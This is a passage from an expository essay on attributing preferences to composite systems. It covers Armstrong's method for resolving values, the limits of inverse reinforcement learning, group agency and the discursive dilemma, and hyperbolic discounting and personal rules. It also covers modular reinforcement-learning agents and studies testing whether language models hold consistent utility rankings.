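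*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* gives Armstrong's method for calculating the result. Each value has a weight and can endorse or oppose other values. Opposition can reduce a value's weight to zero but no further. In one example, somebody wants to be slim and also holds the value "I'm not worried about my weight". The second value can cancel the first, but it shouldn't produce a wish to be fat. Similarly, if the robot's wish for music has a weight of 0.4 and the reviewing module's opposition amounts to 0.6, the result is 0 rather than −0.2, which would mean that the robot wanted silence.

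Values can also oppose each other. Suppose a company's finance and personnel policies each have a weight of 1, and each would cancel the other completely. The method takes the policies one at a time and lets each be reduced only by those before it. If finance comes first, it keeps its weight of 1 and personnel falls to 0. If personnel comes first, the reverse happens. The method then averages the results over both orders, so each policy gets a weight of 1/2. This compromise comes from the averaging, not from either policy, and Armstrong admits that the method contains arbitrary choices.

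Jan Kulveit agreed that the goal is underspecified but doubted that meta-preferences would settle it. Kulveit suggested that, depending on the questions you asked, you could lead the same person to identify either with explicit reasoning and the axioms of expected utility or with universal love and the many nonverbal parts of the mind. Either way, the person would have meta-preferences that supported the values they had arrived at. Armstrong replied that this was almost certainly right, and for that reason wanted to preserve every meta-preference to some degree.

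The robot has the same problem. If the reviewing module deletes "Enjoyment", no remaining module will oppose the change. If another module has already made "Enjoyment" impossible to delete, the robot is just as stable. Both outcomes are self-consistent, so self-consistency doesn't determine which one results. A system can also become self-consistent easily, by deleting every value that might cause a conflict.

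### When the parts only have jobs

In a companion essay, Armstrong answers Hadfield-Menell's question assuming that the parts aren't subagents whose wishes matter. The bottom layer now contains a plan generator, which generates a single plan to turn on the radio and grip B. This plan always works, so the layer never gets any evidence that the radio was unnecessary.

We can work out the plan generator's job without knowing what it "wants". The layer checks whether each of the generator's plans would bring the robot closer to holding B, and it runs plans until the robot is holding B. This would suggest that the generator's job is to find ways of gripping B, even if we couldn't see inside it or trust the variable names.

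Whether it does this job badly depends on the layers above. If a higher layer tries to limit the number of steps the robot takes, the radio is a waste. If a higher layer wants the radio on, the generator is doing well, even though no layer passed that preference down to it. Some other part may have noticed the music and left it alone, or even put it there deliberately. Armstrong therefore works upwards, treating a part's job as whatever the part that calls on it uses it for. Once we know all the jobs, we can estimate the goal of the whole system, which we need before we can say what would count as an improvement.

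By this method, Anger's job on Minsky's sleepy night was to keep him awake, because Work used it for that. But the method works best when the chain of command leads to a top layer, or when some layers assess the others. Minsky's theory has no single central process, and a different agency might use Anger for something else the next day. Armstrong accepts that some systems won't contain enough information to identify one goal.

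### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Researchers who want machines to learn what people value often can't inspect anything like a program, so they use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function (a score for every action in every situation) from what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this requires assumptions about how the person plans.

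We can model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Even if we knew what the person would do in every possible situation, any reward function would fit that behaviour when paired with some planner, since a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour anyway.

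In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob could beat it only with an unlikely pair of tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice decides to call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands. Calling makes sense for either of two opposite goals. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose.

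We might hope to learn more by watching Alice play other hands, but even a complete record of her behaviour would fit all of these explanations:

| What Alice wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She follows a fixed rule that says what to do in each situation |
| To do exactly what she does in each situation | She does what she most wants |
| To avoid doing what she does | She does what she least wants |
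| To win money | She reasons about the cards, with ordinary human mistakes |
| To lose money | She reasons in the same way, but aims at the opposite of what she wants |

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Alice's behaviour, and the top three contain little else, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. The bottom two differ by little more than a pair of minus signs.

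Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the top three, because it has to describe Alice's biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account would have to cover how strong this effect is in Alice and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

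This last step is a conjecture, and a critic on LessWrong attacked it, arguing that the sensible explanation may be long but could still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The critic added that the same reasoning behind the conjecture would also apply to physics. We could posit an empty universe and a "law" that lists everything that happens, instead of separating the laws of nature from the initial state of the universe, yet most people trust simplicity to rule this out.

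The critic is right that a long explanation can still be the shortest available. Armstrong replied that simplicity can't choose between an explanation and its mirror image, such as the last two in the table. A strict preference for short programs might favour one of them by a few symbols, but which one could depend on the programming language. The comparison with physics also misses that we can predict Alice without separating her wants from her mistakes, but we need to separate them to help her. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* makes helping the purpose of a "preference stance", whereas Dennett's intentional stance is for prediction.

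This problem is harder to resolve than a more familiar one described in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Even if we know exactly how somebody plans, their behaviour fixes their reward function only up to a term that depends on the state they are in. For example, if we gave a robot a point whenever it entered a corridor and took the point back whenever it left, its rewards would change but its best route through the building would not. We can remove this ambiguity by watching a perfect planner in enough different environments, but that generally won't remove the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the planner may just make new mistakes in a new environment.

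People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. Armstrong suggests examples such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) proposes that people supply assumptions like these and leave most of the remaining inference to the machine.

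### Behaviour, response to change, and code

Behaviour can reveal much more about a person's goals if we assume that the person plans in layers. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people usually choose between a few familiar routines instead of planning every step. Somebody crossing a city may take a taxi without considering that a friend's bicycle would be faster. An algorithm that assumed careful planning might infer that this person enjoys sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan's algorithm allows for routines, and it predicted the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game of navigating between Wikipedia articles, much more accurately than a version that didn't. It kept its advantage even without exact knowledge of the players' routines. Behaviour can therefore be evidence that somebody wanted to cross the city but used a clumsy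 routine to do it, provided we already have reason to think that the person plans in layers.

We can know an agent's goal without knowing its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and always tries to get the best result for its patients. It has correctly learned what follows each treatment, including the effects on blood pressure. Then it meets patients whose blood pressure is fixed by another drug. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen equally well. For these patients, one model gives the first treatment a 20 percent success rate and the second 80 percent, while the other gives them 80 and 40 percent. We can't tell from the AI's past choices which model it uses, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

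Changing a system's situation, as with the broken radio, can therefore provide evidence about its goal that its ordinary behaviour doesn't. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A mouse that goes right because the cheese is usually there will learn to go left if somebody moves the cheese. A rock blocking a pipe won't grow if the pipe gets wider, so stopping the water isn't its goal.

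By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent on its own, because it would behave the same way if we rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends. So if the robot's radio habit is fixed, we should ask what its programmer would have done on learning that the radio doesn't help with gripping. The habit was a mistake if the programmer would have deleted it; otherwise someone wanted the music, possibly the programmer rather than the robot.

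Code is the most direct evidence of a system's goal when we can read it. In the poker example, one version of Alice's program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. Anyone who read the program would know which goal she had, as long as the variables meant what their names suggested.

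The internal states of a trained neural network are not labelled as beliefs or desires. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through small text mazes towards a goal square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67 percent. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association could be a mistaken belief that keys help or an acquired attraction to keys, and the pickup rates are consistent with both.

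In mazes without keys, Arghal and colleagues trained a second network to read the model's internal map of the maze. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to this map, which suggests that many of the model's errors came from false beliefs rather than a lack of interest in the goal. But the map was blurry, and altering the model's internal states at a single layer didn't change its moves. The second network may have read information that the model contains but doesn't use in this form to choose its moves.

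Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such evidence could measure goals objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we can always divide the possibilities more finely. They think a measurement shows only how well a formal model of goals fits the system. This is a good reason not to expect one exact description of the music program's goal, which might be music, noise or a glowing dial. It is a weaker reason to doubt that we can tell the music program from the mistaken one, since they respond differently to a broken radio.

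Suppose Hadfield-Menell's company runs an expensive canteen. Its managers may believe that good lunches raise profits, or the company may care about its staff, and its accounts would look the same either way. To test this, we could show the board convincing evidence that the canteen loses money. If the board closed it, that would suggest the company wanted profit and had been wrong about the effect of the lunches. If the canteen stayed open, we would have to find out what kept it open. A rule that lets the personnel department protect it would be evidence that the company has a second goal. If one manager had hidden the figures from the board, the goal would be the manager's.

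## How the preferences of groups, persons and parts change one another

If the personnel department at Hadfield-Menell's company can keep the canteen open, what the staff want helps determine what the company wants. A group can also change what its members want, as when a new recruit comes to enjoy long lunches because her colleagues do. If she then makes a rule against dessert, she is trying to control one of her own appetites. So we can't always take the preferences at one level as fixed and work out those at the other levels from them.

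### From members to their group

The simplest theory of group preferences is that a group wants whatever most of its members want. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes a case that this theory handles badly. Suppose three workers own a company and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise so that the company can buy protection against electric shocks. They agree that they should do this only if the danger is serious, the protection would work, and they could all bear the loss of pay. They answer as follows:

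| Question | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the protection work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the loss bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we give up the rise? | No | No | No | No |

Each worker is consistent, since each rejects one of the three reasons and therefore rejects the proposal. But a majority accepts each reason, and nobody accepts the proposal. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. If the company follows the majority on every question, it contradicts itself. If it decides by the votes on the reasons, it gives up a pay rise that all its members want to keep. It could also keep the rise and overrule the majority on one of the reasons, for instance by declaring the loss of pay unbearable when two of the three workers think they could bear it.

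A group can't avoid the problem by voting only on proposals and not on reasons, because its earlier decisions limit its later ones. Pettit imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes, votes in June to spend more on defence, and has to decide in September whether to spend more on everything else. One member wants more for defence and less for everything else. Another wants the reverse, and a third would raise taxes to pay for more of both. Each member's budget is workable. But two of the three oppose higher taxes, two want more for defence, and two want more for everything else, so a party that follows the majority each time will promise to spend more on both without raising taxes, which it can't do.

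Pettit and the philosopher Christian List have proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem resembles Arrow's, but it concerns yes-or-no judgements on logically connected questions rather than rankings. No procedure can always give a complete and consistent set of answers, whatever consistent views the members hold, while also counting every member equally and settling every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question.

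A group can stay consistent if it accepts that it will sometimes have no view. If there are four questions, the group could adopt an answer only when more than three quarters of its members support it. Fewer than a quarter then disagree with each adopted answer, so the members who disagree with at least one make up less than the whole group. At least one member therefore agrees with every answer the group has adopted, and since that member's views are consistent, the group's are too. But among three workers, more than three quarters means all of them. The company would refuse to give up the pay rise and have no opinion about any of the reasons, much as Wentworth's veto committee has gaps in its ranking.

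Pettit expects most groups with a shared purpose to let their reasons and past decisions settle new questions, at least most of the time. A political party would become a laughing-stock if its policies contradicted one another, or if it dropped an old policy whenever a new vote conflicted with it. Pettit describes groups that reason this way as "collectivizing reason", because they require the group's views to be consistent, not just each member's.

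### When a group counts as an agent

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings to get what it wants, given what it believes. Pettit also requires these states to fit together over time. A group that finds evidence against one of its beliefs must tend to give up that belief. If it wants a result and believes that some action would bring it about, it must tend to take that action, other things being equal.

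These conditions exclude many collections of people. Pedestrians on a street share no goals. List also excludes striking workers and villagers who cooperate to provide something for the whole village, even if they share an intention, because we can explain what happens by treating only the individuals as agents. Firms and states are better candidates. Economists predict what firms will do by assuming that they maximise profit, and List remarks that such a firm may fit the textbook picture of a selfish, rational agent better than any human does. If the best explanations of a firm's behaviour have to treat it as an agent, List thinks we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. Dietrich and List reason the same way about preferences.

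The workers' company also shows that a group's attitude can depend on its members' attitudes without matching them. In a second company, all three workers could think that the danger is trivial, the protection useless and the loss of pay unbearable. Everyone in both companies would then oppose giving up the rise. But if both companies let the votes on the reasons decide, the first gives up the rise and the second keeps it. List and Pettit conclude in *Group Agency and Supervenience* that knowing what every member thinks about a proposal isn't enough to tell us what the group thinks about it, and that we also need to know what the members think about the other questions. They add that this isn't mysterious, because the group's judgements still depend entirely on its members' contributions.

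Pettit admits that groups like this are unusual agents. They have no senses of their own, and their judgements and intentions are all-or-nothing, without the degrees of belief and desire that animals have. A preference ranking requires more than this. The first company has put safety above a pay rise, but we can't infer from that decision whether it would accept half the protection for half the money. It would need another vote to decide, and a series of such votes might not fit any single ranking.

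Individualists hold that only a group's members really have attitudes. In the 1970s the philosopher Anthony Quinton argued that when we say the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws, we mean only that all or most industrial workers are. The first company is a counterexample to this simple version, because it decides to give up the rise even though none of its members want to.

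*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) makes a more careful reply, accepting that group agents exist but denying that we need them to explain anything. It argues that List and Pettit's central inference is invalid. A group may often believe what few of its members believe, and its view on one question may depend on the members' views on others, but it doesn't follow that we can't predict the group's view from its members' views. Anyone who knew the workers' answers to all four questions and the company's procedure could work out the result. This is a good objection to the claim that group attitudes are unpredictable, but it is less damaging to Pettit's other claim, that the company holds a view its members don't, because a view can be predictable and still belong to the company.

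Individualists can also point out that the workers don't have to vote honestly. Suppose A knows how the others will vote and cares more about the pay rise than about the official reasons. A can vote that the danger isn't serious, which creates a majority against that reason and defeats the proposal. The company then does what its members wanted, and the procedure that was supposed to give it a mind of its own has made no difference. The company has also officially concluded that the danger isn't serious, although A and C both think it is.

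How often this happens depends on what the members care about. If the company treats its conclusions as binding, A's vote may backfire. Next month the company may refuse to buy insulated tools because it has already concluded that the danger isn't serious. Sticking to past decisions makes the company look like an agent, and it also gives members a reason to vote honestly, but only if they expect to care about the later decisions.

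Court decisions can test this disagreement. A court sometimes states a premise that only a minority of its judges support. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* argues that this premise should have as much force in later cases as reasoning the majority supported if the court has a mind of its own, and less if the court's views are just those of its judges. The study finds no gap between the attitudes of the court and those of its members, which favours the individualists. But the force of a precedent depends on how later judges read the decision, and a company that carries out its own conclusions, even ones its members dislike, could still pass List and Pettit's tests.

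### From a group to its members

People often adopt the tastes of those they identify with. Doyle observes that many people read about films, cars or fashions partly to find out what the people they identify with like, "and hence whether they should like the movie too". Fear of embarrassment or of being left out can have the same effect. Doyle argues from these examples that people choose how they think and what they like, as well as what they do.

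A person who follows her friends' tastes may or may not come to share them. Suppose the writer's friends all love a long, slow film. She might go to see it because their enthusiasm is evidence that she would enjoy it, in which case she has learned something about the film but her taste hasn't changed. She might be bored but say that she loved it, which changes only what she says. Or she might want to be the kind of person who enjoys such films, and keep watching them until she does. Only in the last case do her friends change her taste, and they do so through a meta-preference, her wish to like what they like.

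Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in 2006 on how other people's choices influence a person's own. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them, and download the ones they wanted. Some visitors chose without seeing what others had chosen. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds", and saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. The most popular songs took a larger share of the downloads in these worlds than among people who chose alone. Which songs became popular also differed between worlds. One song that came 26th among people choosing alone came first in one world and 40th in another.

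Visitors entered the worlds at random, so it is very unlikely that one world happened to contain more people who liked that song. A few early downloads could make a song look popular and lead to more downloads. But a visitor with little time may have tried the popular songs first, and people rarely download a song they haven't heard. To show that the group had changed somebody's taste, an experimenter would want her to hear the same songs whether or not they were popular, learn what other people thought of them, and rate them again in private some weeks later.

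The download counts came from the visitors and then influenced later visitors, so each world's taste was partly a cause and partly an effect of its members' choices. This complicates Quinton's view, because if new members keep adopting a group's preferences, most members will eventually want what the group wants. A survey will then seem to show that the group's preference is only a summary of theirs, though the survey can't show which came first.

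Most theories of group choice leave out how groups, persons and parts change one another's preferences, which is one reason Kulveit wants a theory that covers influence in both directions. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, the founding statement of Kulveit's group, gives the example of a conflict between a company and one of its teams, which compete for the loyalty of the same employees. If a recruit identifies with her team and adopts its opinion of head office, the team gains an ally without offering her anything she already wanted.

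### How a person bargains with her later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes inner conflict as a contest between the same person at different times. It starts from the way people value delayed rewards. According to the hyperbolic discount formula, a reward of size A that arrives after a delay of D is now worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures how impatient the person is. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, a study of cigarette smokers, gives an example in which somebody with a k of 0.003 per day chooses between $450 now and $900 in a year. The $900 is worth 900 / (1 + 0.003 × 365), or about $430, so she takes the $450.

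Now suppose somebody had offered her the same choice a year earlier, when the $450 was one year away and the $900 was two:

| When she chooses | Value of the $450 | Value of the $900 | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the $450 is available | $215 | $282 | $900 |
| On the day the $450 is available | $450 | $430 | $450 |

She prefers the larger reward until about 32 days before the smaller one becomes available, then changes her mind without having learned anything new. The formula produces this reversal because value falls quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. If each day's delay took away the same proportion of a reward's value, an extra year's delay would reduce both values by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

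So the person who plans a year ahead and the person who stands at the counter want different things, and Ainslie treats them as successive selves with partly conflicting interests. Because one formula generates both preferences, the conflict doesn't require separate patient and impatient parts of the brain. The formula therefore fits the idea that a person has a single planner, as well as the brain scans in which Kable and Glimcher found one signal for the value of immediate and delayed rewards. But it also predicts that people will become more patient when both rewards are further away, which Kable and Glimcher's follow-up experiment did not find. Some people reverse their preferences in some choices, but we can't assume that everyone does.

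The planner's self can't give orders to the later one, but she can change what the later one is choosing between. Suppose the same offer will come up once a year. Instead of deciding each time, she decides now for the whole series. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, describe a model in which a series of rewards is worth the sum of the discounted values of the rewards in it. Applying that sum to the yearly offer gives these values on the day the first $450 is available:

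| Number of yearly choices she settles at once | Always take the $450 | Always wait for the $900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450 | $430 |
| 2 | $665 | $712 |
| 3 | $806 | $922 |

With two or more choices in the series, she prefers to wait. The immediate $450 is still tempting, but it is only one reward in the total. All the others are at least a year away, and at that distance she prefers the larger ones.

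In ordinary life she doesn't have to settle the whole series at once. She can take the money today and promise herself to wait next time. But Ainslie argues that she may treat today's choice as evidence about her later choices. If she gives in now, she has less reason to believe she will hold out next year.

We can calculate how strong this belief has to be when there are two choices. Waiting today costs her about $20, the difference between $450 and $430. Waiting next year is worth about $67 more to her today than giving in next year. So she does better by waiting now if giving in would raise her chance of giving in next year by more than about 30 percentage points. She has in effect made a personal rule, and the only penalty for breaking it is losing confidence that she will keep it later. Ngo relies on a similar expectation in hoping that an agent would keep its younger self's promises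 so that its later selves would keep the promises it makes now.

The calculation also shows how such a rule can fail. If it is her birthday, she may tell herself that what she does on a birthday doesn't predict what she will do in ordinary years. Once she believes that, she no longer thinks giving in puts next year's $900 at risk, so she again prefers today's $450. A rule with no exceptions is safer than one that allows for special occasions, because she can find a reason to call almost any day special.

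Experiments give some support to this account. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, found four experiments on choosing in series, and in three of them people became more patient. Two of the experiments compared three groups that faced the same choice every few weeks. The first group chose freely each time. The experimenters told the second group that a person's first choice usually predicts the later ones, but left them free to choose differently. The third group's first choice decided all the rest. The second group was more patient than the first, and the third was more patient still.

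The second group is the most informative about personal rules, because these people could have taken the early reward and waited the next time, but they thought about the first choice differently. The remark may also have hinted at the answer the experimenters hoped for, so part of the effect could be politeness. In the study of smokers, choosing in series changed how people valued delayed losses more than how they valued delayed gains.

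A person who doesn't trust her own rules can take the option away instead. Scott Garrabrant and two philosophers, Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, show how to represent this in *Cartesian Frames* (2021). They describe a choice as a table with a row for each thing the agent can do and a column for each way the world might be. One of their examples is a driver choosing between two roads:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
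|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the driver makes a binding commitment to take the highway, the first row disappears from the table. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the driver after the commitment, who has fewer options, as a subagent of the driver before it. The same mathematical definition makes a sales department a subagent of its corporation. A personal rule, unlike a binding commitment, leaves both rows in the table, so the driver can still turn towards the sea.

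### Rules that forbid without preventing

Doyle's theory allows both kinds of restriction and applies them at every level. In this theory, a "body" can be anything from a society to a person to a mental faculty. At any moment, each body has a set of members, a range of possible states and an actual state. A body's state consists of its attitudes, such as beliefs, preferences and intentions. Its members are also bodies, with their own members and attitudes, and a single attitude can count as a body with no members.

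A body can have attitudes about other bodies, including its own members. One of Doyle's examples is the intention "if each of my members believes something, so should I", which makes a group believe whatever all its members believe. Another is the intention that two particular bodies should not both be members, which a club might adopt to avoid admitting two rivals. Such intentions can also let a group influence its members. A club could intend that each member should like whatever the club likes, and a new member could intend to like whatever the club likes.

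Such an intention works as a law, and a member that doesn't satisfy it is in what Doyle calls an illegal state with respect to that body. But strictly speaking, a body's members are part of its environment, so the body can have exactly the attitudes it is supposed to have while its members do something else. Suppose the workers' company has given up the pay rise and bought insulated gloves, and now intends that everybody will wear them. A never thought the gloves would work and doesn't wear them. A's state is illegal with respect to the company, but it is still possible. The company still has its intention, and may wrongly believe that everyone is wearing gloves.

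Doyle contrasts laws like this with constitutive ones, which determine what states can occur. If the company rewired its machines to start only when the operator had gloves on, nobody could run one with bare hands. The committed driver is under a restriction of this second kind. The woman with the $450 in front of her has only her rule, so she could take the money, though doing so would be illegal by that rule. On this theory, constitutions, charters, regulations and personal rules all work in much the same way, and differ mainly in who makes them and how hard they are to change. Her rule is easy to change because she made it and is also the person it restrains.

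The theory also describes how a whole person can reshape her parts. Doyle suggests that an agent may contain a special member, its self-image, whose attitudes represent the agent to itself. Sometimes the self-image just reflects a selection of the agent's other attitudes, and sometimes the agent changes its other attitudes to fit the self-image. A smoker who begins to think of herself as a non-smoker may at first be wrong about what she wants. If she then starts avoiding the places where she used to smoke and loses her taste for smoking, her self-image has become accurate because she changed to fit it. Doyle compares the agent's general attitudes to Freud's id, the self-image to the ego, and the laws that connect them to the superego.

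The same state can be legal with respect to one body and illegal with respect to another. A also belongs to a family, which may intend that nobody bring home less money than promised. By accepting the company's decision about the pay rise, A satisfies the company's law and breaks the family's. Doyle's theory can describe both results, but it gives no general way to predict which law A will obey. To predict that, we would need to know what A cares about, what A expects to happen after breaking each law, and whether A has come to want what the company wants. If A has, the company no longer needs the law.

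## What experiments with artificial systems show

A programmer can build an artificial agent's parts separately, choose what to reward each one for, and compare the result with an agent that has no such parts. Nobody can remove Sleep from Minsky's mind to see what Work would do without it. Researchers can also ask a language model the same question many times, or rerun a team of models with one instruction changed.

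### An agent with a module for each need

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues built a small simulated world in which an agent has to keep four internal levels, such as food and water, close to a target of 5. Each resource is most plentiful in a different corner of a grid. The agent sees only the squares around it and moves one square at a time. Every level falls slowly, so an agent that stays with the food runs out of water. The agent starts with all four levels at 0.5 and has to learn during a single life of 30,000 steps.

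They compared two designs that both use Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate how much reward each move will lead to. One design has a single network, whose reward depends on how much closer the four levels, taken together, have moved to their targets. The other has four networks, or modules. Each module receives the same input as the single network, but its reward depends on only one level. The agent adds up the modules' estimates for each move and makes the move with the highest total. Suppose the food module's estimates are 3 for a step north and 2 for a step east, the water module's are 0 and 2, and each of the other two modules gives both steps the same estimate. The agent goes east, although the food module's estimate is higher for north. The four modules together had about as many adjustable parameters as the single network, so the modular agent's better performance wasn't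 due to its size.

Learners like these usually have to move at random for a while, or they may keep repeating the first tolerable routine they find. The single network did better when Dulberg and colleagues gave it a longer random phase, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks with a random phase of one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules explore for one another. When thirst outweighs the other needs, the water module leads the agent to places where the food module would not have led it, and the food module learns what is there.

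The modular agent also coped better with a sudden change. Halfway through its life, the experimenters fixed one level at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced. The modular agent kept its other three levels near their targets, while the single network's drifted and didn't clearly recover.

Some of this difference may come from the reward formula rather than from having one network. The single network's reward is the fall in its "drive", which is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of each level's distance from its target. If only the food level is off, by 1, correcting it gives a reward of 1. But if another level is stuck 15 away from its target, the same correction lowers the drive only from about 225.002 to 225, giving a reward of about 0.002. The food module would still get 1, because its reward doesn't depend on the stuck level. A single network rewarded with the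 sum of the four modules' rewards would also get 1. Testing that network would show how much the separate modules contribute.

The follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found similar advantages in a variety of environments, and its modular agents continued to cope as the number of needs grew. It attributes this partly to exploration and partly to more efficient representation. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* found that modular networks also did better than undivided ones on unfamiliar versions of a navigation task, even when the undivided ones had ten times their original training. But those modules don't serve separate needs, so this result supports dividing up the work more than dividing up the goals.

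Dulberg's modules have a much better claim to preferences than Work does. Each is a separate, identifiable network that scores every available move. Each also makes trade-offs. A reward one step away counted for half as much as an immediate one, so the food module would give up some progress towards its target now for more than twice as much on the next step. If we disconnected the other modules, we could predict that the agent would head for the food and let its water run out.

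The whole agent also ranks moves, and unlike any of its modules, it trades food against water. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that having several drives doesn't rule out a single reward, because a fixed formula can merge them. But when the modules use Q-learning, each one estimates the value of a move as if it would also choose all the later moves, though the others will often overrule it. The agent's totals therefore rank its next moves clearly, but they needn't match any ranking of how its life as a whole could go.

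The 2023 study suggests that the same advantages may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves". The simulations give a reason evolution could have favoured a divided brain, but they aren't evidence that it did. An undivided brain could also produce the conflicts people report.

### Whether a language model has a single ranking

Developers don't build language models out of modules for separate needs, so any preferences have to emerge from training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences by asking 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, answering "A" or "B". One outcome was "You receive a pet parrot", and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and counted how often the model chose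 each one.

They then looked for a utility function that fitted these counts. Their method assumes that a model's utility for an outcome varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. The model chooses X over Y whenever X's utility happens to be higher, which has a probability of

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If X's average is 1 higher than Y's and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose X about 84 percent of the time. No choice of averages will fit well if the model's choices often go in circles.

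The fit was better in larger models. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) was below 1 percent, compared with 25 percent for random choices. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the gambles' outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues could partly read the utilities from the models' internal activity. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

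On a choice-based account, this is strong evidence that a large model has preferences. But averaging over the two orders can hide how much the order affects the choice. Suppose a model chooses X 90 percent of the time when X comes first and 40 percent of the time when it comes second. The average is 65 percent, so X gets the higher utility, even though the model usually chooses Y when Y comes first. A model that always chose the first option would average 50 percent on every pair and appear indifferent.

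Orderly answers may also have little to do with how a model acts. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with outcomes such as saving various numbers of animals. The fitted utilities almost always rose with the number saved, but a model could produce that order just by knowing that a hundred is more than ten. The study reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour.

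Wording can matter even more than order. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models a voting puzzle in which everyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die unless at least about half of the voters choose B. One version stressed the voter's own survival, and the other stressed that everyone would survive if most people chose B. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials with the self-interested wording and 68.8 percent with the cooperative wording. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's rose only from 25 to 35 percent.

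A model with one fixed ranking and fixed beliefs would have answered both versions the same way, but a model that answered them differently may have changed its beliefs rather than its preferences. B is safe if most other voters choose it, and the cooperative wording may lead a model to expect that they will. Asking each model how many people it expected to choose B would help separate the two explanations.

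Preferences about time also look less settled than the averages suggest. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued delayed money according to a hyperbolic curve like the one Ainslie uses for people, but they excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve from the main analysis. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) concludes from tests of Alibaba's Qwen3 models that language models lack the stable preferences between sooner and later rewards that people have.

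Forced choices may cause some of this instability. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), researchers can't learn which of two values, such as honesty and helpfulness, a model ranks higher unless they make it choose between them. But if they allow only two answers, the model's choice becomes very sensitive to how they ask the question. The study therefore keeps the conflict between the values but offers more than two answers.

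Other studies found much more stability. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models about flights, restaurants and consumer products. When they repeated the questions, each model's favourites settled quickly, and the answers depended more on the model than on the wording. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models answered 92 policy questions while pretending to be American voters, then again as language models. When answering as language models, several refused to take a position, but those that answered most of the questions largely agreed with their earlier answers. A model can answer familiar questions like these consistently and still have no settled answer to a strange puzzle about survival.

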